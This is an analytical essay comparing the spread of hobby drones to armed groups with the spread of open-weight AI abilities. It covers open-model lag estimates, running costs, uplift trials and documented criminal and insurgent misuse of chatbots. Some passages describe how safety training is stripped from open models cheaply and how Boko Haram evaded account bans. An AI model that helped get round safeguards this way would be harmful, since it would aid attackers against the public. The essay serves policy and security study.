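Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, civilians and fighters together, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths rose by 600 per cent in a year and attacks by 81 per cent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people. ACLED names Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt as suppliers of the army's drone technology and says that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF. The Emirates deny arming it. UN monitors attributed nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths they documented in the first ten months of 2026 to drones, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026).

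Cheaper drones are most common further west. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation, used unpublished ACLED data on JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region. In September 2023 a JNIM quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali, had together carried out 235 in four countries.

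The FLA's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its members in 2023 on a 30-day course outside Mali. He said its drone unit first used attack drones in July 2024, against Malian and Russian forces. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Reuters could not establish where the FLA or its ally JNIM got their drones, or whether JNIM benefited from the FLA's training. Experts told Reuters that the groups use commercial models smuggled across the desert. UN experts have reported that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its branches in the region.

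Even a single attack can be hard to classify. When Islamic State's Sahel branch raided the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, on 29 January 2026, some reports described drones and others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*, says it would be the branch's first drone attack in Niger if the reports of drones were right.

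African governments have also killed many civilians with drones. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counted at least 943 civilian deaths in 50 drone incidents in Africa between November 2021 and November 2024, according to Swissinfo. Ethiopian drone strikes caused 490 of those deaths.

### Criminal groups in Latin America

Mexican cartels began dropping explosives from drones in significant numbers around 2020. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks that year, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Brazil's Comando Vermelho gang bombed police from drones during a 2025 raid in Rio de Janeiro, as Ginn notes.

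Drone attacks in Colombia are the most closely counted in the region, but the counts disagree. ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). ACLED merges strikes on the same place and day, which probably explains part of the gap. The ministry may also hear of attacks on remote bases that newspapers don't report.

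Two more counts cover 2026. B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026) reports that Colombia's ombudswoman, Iris Marín, counted 121 drone attacks by guerrilla groups from January to May, up 146 per cent on the same months of 2025. The attacks killed 21 people and injured 145, about a third of them civilians. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) reports that the Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian research group, counted 323 attacks from January to September, up 95 per cent. All four counts show that attacks rose very quickly.

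### What manufacturers and governments tried

DJI, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, has tried twice to keep its products out of a war. In early 2017 it added much of northern Iraq and parts of Syria to the areas where its software would stop a drone from flying. Sellers were already offering modifications that removed such limits, and pilots could defeat some of them by blocking the drone's satellite positioning signal. Attacks declined later that year, but Islamic State was also losing its cities, so the software's effect can't be isolated.

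In April 2022 DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, saying that it did not want its drones used in combat, but they kept arriving. A year after the invasion, the New York Times examined Russian customs data and found that China had sent Russia more than 12 million dollars' worth of drones and parts. Nearly 70 Chinese exporters had sold 26 brands, including DJI. Ukraine bought so many drones through other countries that its prime minister said in 2023 that it was taking 60 per cent of world production of DJI's Mavics. A manufacturer that stops its own sales to a country has little power over resellers who buy stock lawfully elsewhere.

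China's government had more leverage, because Chinese factories also make most of the motors, batteries and cameras that go into home-built drones. From September 2023 it required export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and long-range radios. It also put temporary controls on some consumer drones and banned the export of any civilian drone the seller knew was for military use. A year later it dropped the controls on consumer drones, tightened the controls on some components, and kept the ban on exports for military use.

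Ukrainian manufacturers told reporters that Chinese suppliers turned them away or charged more, and that they had to order through middlemen. They also began making more of the parts themselves. Ukraine still produced more than two million drones in 2024, according to its government, and Goxho cites a target of seven million for 2026. China's limits thus made production slower and more expensive but did not prevent a large increase. They also affected a country at war, which could organise whole industries around the shortage.

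Western governments tried to restrict Russia's supply of weapons components. In 2022 researchers from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, took apart 27 Russian weapons and communications systems and found at least 450 foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. The United States, the European Union and their partners widened their export bans and sanctioned traders who supplied Russia. Economists at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues later found that Russia's imports of the goods that matter most on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent lower by value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the controls.

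A rise in the value of trade can hide a fall in quantity if prices have gone up, as they had here. Researchers at the Bank of Finland compared what Chinese exporters charged in 2021 and 2024. The price of export-controlled goods sold to Russia had risen by 87 per cent on average, while that of similar goods sold elsewhere had risen by 9 per cent. Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but bought 13 per cent fewer. This is the clearest measurement of what denial achieves with dual-use parts, and it shows that the controls acted something like a heavy tax.

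An insurgent group can usually afford to pay more for drones. If a drone costs 500 dollars and the price doubles, the group still spends far less than the value of the truck or aircraft it hopes to destroy. Groups can also make some drone parts themselves. In late November 2026, police in the Colombian city of Pasto seized three 3D printers that suspected guerrillas had used to make frames, propellers and parts for explosive devices. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, told the Associated Press that groups had turned to manufacturing as it became harder to bring drones into the country legally. He also thought that making them was cheaper. If he is right, the import restrictions did not raise the groups' costs for long, although the groups still have to buy motors, batteries and radios, which a printer cannot make.

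The war in Ukraine is another source of drones. According to Ginn, an Italian prosecutor warned in July 2026 that mafia groups were adding drones from the war's black market to their older stocks of Yugoslav guns.

### How AI reached small drones

AI was added to small drones mainly to counter jamming, which usually cuts the pilot's radio link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Engineers in Russia and Ukraine added a cheap onboard computer that locks on to the target the pilot has chosen and completes the approach. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's military technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

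Most of the technology in these drones began as civilian projects. Volunteers have developed free autopilot programs since the late 2000s, and farmers, surveyors and university laboratories rely on them. One of these programs, ArduPilot, reportedly helped steady the drones that Ukraine smuggled into Russia by truck and launched at four air bases in June 2025. Swissinfo cites an estimate that each drone cost 600 to 1,000 dollars, and a NATO official's assessment that about 40 aircraft were damaged. Software that recognises objects in images has a similar history. Joseph Redmon, who created a popular free program of this kind called YOLO, stopped working on computer vision in 2020 because its military uses troubled him. Other programmers already had copies and continued to improve them.

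Export rules barely touch this software, because it falls under the published-information exclusion. The MTCR's annex has an equivalent exemption.

There is much less evidence that armed groups are using AI for targeting. The analyst Rida Lyammouri said in early 2026 that offline AI tools were helping Sahel groups' drones evade detection and jamming, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*. He also said the groups used AI to produce training material and propaganda, and named the French company Mistral's open models. But the published counts rarely record how a drone found its target, and Reuters describes the drones that have spread to West Africa as flown by remote pilots. Fighters can also avoid jamming without AI by steering a drone through a thin optical cable that unrolls behind it. The drone case, in which a group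 adds target-recognition software, therefore goes somewhat beyond what investigators have documented.

### Sponsors, shops and skills

The counts support Cora Morris of Drone Wars UK, who told Swissinfo that the MTCR, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Wassenaar Arrangement had not curbed the spread or misuse of drones. They are weak evidence for the conclusion, common among critics of arms control, that denial itself has failed, because nobody applied it to the drones in question. A Mavic falls outside every technical threshold, and most buyers could order one without showing identification. The measures that did apply to small drones came late, and each covered only one company or one producing country.

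Others think restrictions at least raised costs and slowed some groups down. The Russian price data support the claim about costs, but for a state under sanctions. Evidence of delay is harder to find. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, describes groups in Africa moving from gathering intelligence with drones to attacking with them. JNIM's first recorded drone bombing came almost seven years after Islamic State's at Mosul, although suitable drones were on sale throughout. There were too few controls to explain that gap. More plausibly, the groups lacked know-how and examples to copy, which they later got from the war in Ukraine, travelling trainers and online videos. Bata and Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, likewise attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to open-source knowledge and informal networks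 for sharing it, as well as to commercial parts.

State sponsorship explains much of the harm. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state actors took place in the Middle East and North Africa, where Iran has armed several of its allies. In Sudan, where both sides have foreign suppliers, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, whereas the 121 attacks in Colombia killed 21. The comparison is rough, because the Sudan total includes the army's strikes and the two wars differ in many other ways. But a drone that can carry a large warhead hundreds of kilometres is hard to build from hobby parts, and groups that have one generally got it with a government's help.

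But state sponsors do not explain why so many groups have drones. No government is known to have supplied Colombia's guerrillas, Mexico's cartels or most of Myanmar's local militias with theirs. Hundreds of groups could get short-range drones from shops and online sellers, while sponsors gave a few groups the longer-range weapons that do the most damage. The two problems need different remedies. Existing rules already forbid much of what sponsors do, including arming the Houthis in breach of a UN embargo, but governments lack the will or unity to punish it. No comparable rule exists for short-range drones, and stricter controls would also burden millions of farmers, photographers and rescue workers.

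### How far the lesson carries to software

Once software is public, it should be harder to keep from armed groups than drones are. An armed group loses a drone with almost every attack, so it has to keep buying, and each purchase gives a seller or customs officer another chance to notice. Hackers can download a model once and use it indefinitely. What happened to DJI's flight limits is also close to what happens to the safeguards on an open-weight model. DJI built the limits into its drones, but owners had physical control of the drones, and someone soon sold a way around the limits.

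The drone record is a poorer guide to AI models whose developers have not released the weights. Hobby drones were a mass-market product for years before Islamic State armed one, so governments never had the option of restricting them while only a few laboratories had them. Governments have that option with a leading AI model for as long as its developer keeps the weights private.

Skill may matter more than either. If a lack of know-how kept insurgents from using drones for years, as it seems to have hindered Aum Shinrikyo's work with anthrax, a model that teaches beginners could shorten the delay for the next weapon. That worry applies less to the hackers in the model case, who already know how to break into networks and mainly gain speed from the model.

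Defence looks more promising for software than for drones, because a software fix costs almost nothing to copy. Colombia's previous government announced a national anti-drone shield estimated to cost 1.8 billion dollars, but the current government has abandoned it, saying it is not financially or technically viable.

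## How fast dangerous AI abilities spread, and how they have been used

Unlike hobby drones, a new AI ability is usually available to only a few people at first. Supporters of denial and supporters of resilience disagree about how long that lasts and how much harm follows once the ability spreads.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and a downloadable model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly sold closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached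 the same score. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out. Earlier flagship releases ranged from 71 days behind for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

According to *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of findings, open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate index of hacking ability, the group found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

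Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two open models released in the first half of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. The easiest tasks were within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest normally need ten years' experience in security. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

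Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses estimates from the evaluation group METR of the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half its attempts. Mozilla fitted curves to those estimates and found that the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, with open models 4.4 months behind. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). When closed models reach 12-hour tasks, open ones manage tasks of about 7 hours.

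| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Open models as a group | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
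| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Timing explains some of the differences. Raschka's figure dates from a month after a strong release, and it will grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. AISI compared release dates, so its result stays fixed, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it covers.

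The measured lag also depends on the test, because developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may partly explain why lags on hacking look longer, since experts built AISI's simulated networks specifically for testing. But CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a shorter lag on hacking for GLM-5.2, which it rated level with a February 2026 model on hacking and a December 2025 model overall.

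These figures probably understate how long defenders have, because the best closed models exist for some time before they go on sale. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, used Mythos before it went on sale. The House committee chairs' comparison of Mythos Preview with a Z.ai model implies a gap of about five months, though the comparison relies on one developer's test.

A delay of two to seven months is therefore realistic for most abilities, and none of the measurements indicates a delay of years. AISI warns that its results cannot be applied to other fields. A developer could in principle train an open model to be good at programming and poor at virology, so the delay for biological weapons may be quite different.

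### What it takes to run one

A machine needs enough memory to hold the weights of any model it runs. The space required is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the storage used for each. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion weights and stores most of them in half a byte each, so it fits in 16 gigabytes. Nvidia launched a gaming card with that much memory in 2025 for 429 dollars. The larger gpt-oss-120b needs one professional card with 80 gigabytes, which costs around 30,000 dollars.

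The strongest open models are much bigger. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* estimates that the machine needed to run a leading open model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. The model needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. Such a machine is too expensive for a hobbyist but not for a ransomware gang. In 2025 Anthropic caught one criminal who was demanding more than 500,000 dollars from some victims. A gang could also rent the chips, so it would not have to smuggle them.

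Many users don't need their own hardware to run open models, because companies run the models on their servers and charge by use. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's Opus models, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hosting company could screen requests, as the developer of a closed model does. RUSI reviewed the public documents of five hosting companies and found that none described a compulsory filter on every request and answer.

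Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. That result comes from general tests, and a small model may do well on those but still fail to complete a long cyberattack. If the same lag holds for hacking, a new ability would reach well-funded groups within about half a year and anyone with a gaming computer some months later.

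### Removing safeguards

Removing the safety training from an open model takes little time or money. RUSI reports that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, removed it from a small version of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 in about five minutes for under a dollar, and from a version nearly nine times larger in well under an hour.

Some newer models have such weak safeguards that a criminal would hardly need to get around them. AISI's testers said that safeguards on the two open models did little to impede their work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and that the model refused none of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

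Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In 2024 one team trained models to keep refusing harmful requests even after thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but another team soon showed that modest changes to the retraining defeated the protection. The best result so far came in 2025, when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked at AISI, removed texts related to biological threats from the training data so that the models never learned the material. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, more than ten times as many as earlier methods had, and kept almost all their other abilities.

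Even if filtering keeps a model from learning about a pathogen, the model can still work with a document about it that the user supplies. Filtering also suits a narrow subject such as virology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Only the developer can filter the training data, and only before publishing the model, so filtering is a natural condition for a government to attach to a release.

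### Who has misused AI, and with which models

According to RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threaten to publish their data. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The criminal mostly tried weak passwords on devices left open to the internet, and usually moved on when a network was well defended.

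RUSI's survey includes two more cases. Google reported in May 2026 that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it was highly confident they had developed the exploit with AI. In July OpenAI blocked a scam network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and impersonating police officers. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had warned in 2024 that scam centres in the region were adopting AI-generated text and fake video.

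Cases involving open models are fewer and more unusual. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to use AI, a program that ran gpt-oss-20b, but it turned out to be a university experiment in New York. A month earlier Ukraine's cyber defence agency had found malware that sent requests to Qwen, Alibaba's open model, but the agency attributed the attack to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* carries a Reuters account of a study in which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys watched thousands of computers running open models for 293 days. Criminals could easily take over many of these machines and use them for spam or phishing, but the researchers did not show how often this had happened.

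Sexual abuse images of children are one clear case where wider access to open models has led to more harm. Offenders make these images largely with open image models that they run on their own computers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-made images.

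*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, UNIDIR, 17 November 2026) examines the growing risk that malicious non-state actors will get hold of open-source AI, and why policy has not kept pace. The shortage of confirmed cases of open-source misuse may mislead policymakers. Threat reports come from companies that can see how customers use their closed models, whereas investigators learn of misuse on a criminal's own machine only if they seize the computer or the criminal leaves traces. Published cases would therefore over-represent closed models even if criminals used both kinds equally. Closed models have also been more capable and easier to use, which gives criminals a reason to prefer them.

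#### Terrorist attacks and armed groups

Police have linked chatbots to a few attacks by individuals. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet. The FBI said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chat program to research explosions. Neither case shows that the attacker needed the chatbot.

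Tests suggest that others could get similar help. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all chatbots that their developers can monitor. In October the group Tech Against Terrorism said that three in five of the AI models it tested had failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

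The fullest evidence on an armed group comes from Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian insurgency that has split into two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Both factions had set up special AI units, which put commanders' questions to the models and passed the answers back. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops and taught selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

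The former members said they had used AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan raids and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One recalled sending 200 fighters on an attack and losing 60, and said the group had learned from AI that 20 could sometimes be enough. Another told Juelich that the group had used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over army trenches, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. A filter would probably treat a request for help with motorcycle jumps as harmless.

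Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's fighting and does not say it made any attack possible. Former members may also exaggerate or misremember. Her evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, so some of the gaps in safeguards the fighters exploited may have closed since.

The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Meta and DeepSeek have published model weights, but Boko Haram's AI units worked through accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. If a company blocked one account, trained users switched to another. So the group did not need a downloadable model, and companies that could have monitored its use did not stop it. The closest thing to a report of an armed group using open models is analyst Rida Lyammouri's remark about Mistral's models in the Sahel, which is thin evidence.

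### Does AI help beginners?

Unlike threat reports, controlled studies can show what criminals would have managed without AI, because they give one group of people a model and another only the internet. In biology, the results depend heavily on whether participants had to write something or make something.

In an early trial published in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to research steps in creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and half also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

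Models soon became more helpful on written tasks. In May 2025 Anthropic asked small groups of people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The company released the model under stricter safeguards, partly because it could no longer rule out that the model would give a novice serious help. In a trial published in February 2026 by Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without them.

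Laboratory work gave a different result. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that used harmless materials but together resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could just about be due to chance. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the data were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

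Models gave beginners a great deal of knowledge but, at that time, little practical skill. The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old, and newer ones may coach people better. Even so, the trial is the best evidence that DNA suppliers and others who control physical materials still have time to act.

Fewer trials have tested whether AI helps people hack. In 2024 Meta had 62 employees practise breaking into computers for an hour using only the internet, then for another hour using its open model Llama 3 405B as well. With the model, novices completed 22 per cent more stages and experts completed 6 per cent fewer, but neither change was large enough to be conclusive.

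Models can now carry out much of a hacking attack themselves, rather than only coaching a person through it. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, where GLM-5.2 stalled. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not keep to a long plan. Either way, a group using such a model needs people who can take over when it gets stuck.

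### Can repairs keep up?

The case for Toner's adaptation buffer depends on defenders repairing software before downloadable models catch up. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models allows a rough check. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck, in which the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers.

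That makes 5,083 flaws, of which maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent. If the work began with Project Glasswing in April and continued at a steady rate, they fixed about 31 a month. At that rate, the remaining flaws would take 13 years to fix, and maintainers would fix between 124 and 217 over a lag of four to seven months.

But attackers exploit very few flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the share exploited had stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that rate applied to the ledger, attackers would exploit about 71 of its flaws. Maintainers fixing 31 a month could fix all 71 in under two and a half months, well inside the lag, provided they knew which ones to fix. If they fixed flaws in random order, they would fix only about three of the 71 in seven months.

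This makes sorting the flaws more urgent than finding more of them. AI can help sort them by testing which ones an attacker could really use. The calculation is crude because some maintainers will have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. The flaws Anthropic chose to report may also be more serious than average, in which case more than 71 would matter.

The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a period when writing an exploit usually took skilled labour, and that is changing. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had sent them to users. The model did this for six releases, at about 1,000 dollars each.

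Harm can also grow while the percentage of flaws exploited stays the same. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Because the share exploited stayed at 1.4 per cent, the number exploited roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to perhaps 1,400. The figures do not separate criminals from government hackers, or attacks with AI from attacks without it.

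### Skill, organisation and intent

Sceptics think access was never the main obstacle for dangerous groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives several reasons, though it warns that smaller wars may make catastrophic terrorism more likely. Knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only thing a group lacked. Many groups depend on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy, and would lose that support by killing on a huge scale. Groups that do want mass casualties still need materials and a working organisation, and even Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax.

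The laboratory trial supports the sceptics, and so do two other cases. The criminal in Amazon's report moved on when he met good defences, and most armed groups began using hobby drones to drop bombs only long after the drones went on sale.

Their opponents reply that AI is lowering the knowledge barrier and that the other barriers may not hold. Juelich's interviews suggest that a group can overcome a lack of skill by organising. Boko Haram's factions learned to use AI from visiting trainers, as armed groups had earlier learned to use drones, and then built units that would keep working if they lost any one expert. Some of the former members she interviewed were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the group has so far used AI only for conventional fighting. An armed group like the one in the drone case could also get help from visiting trainers with its target-recognition software.

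The sceptics' argument is strongest for biological weapons, where intent is rare and the work takes hands-on skill. It is much weaker for the hackers in the model case, who already have the intent, can rent the machines, and don't need the goodwill of a local population to carry out extortion. They are limited mostly by the number of skilled hours they can put into each victim, and a model that works through the night on its own supplies those hours.
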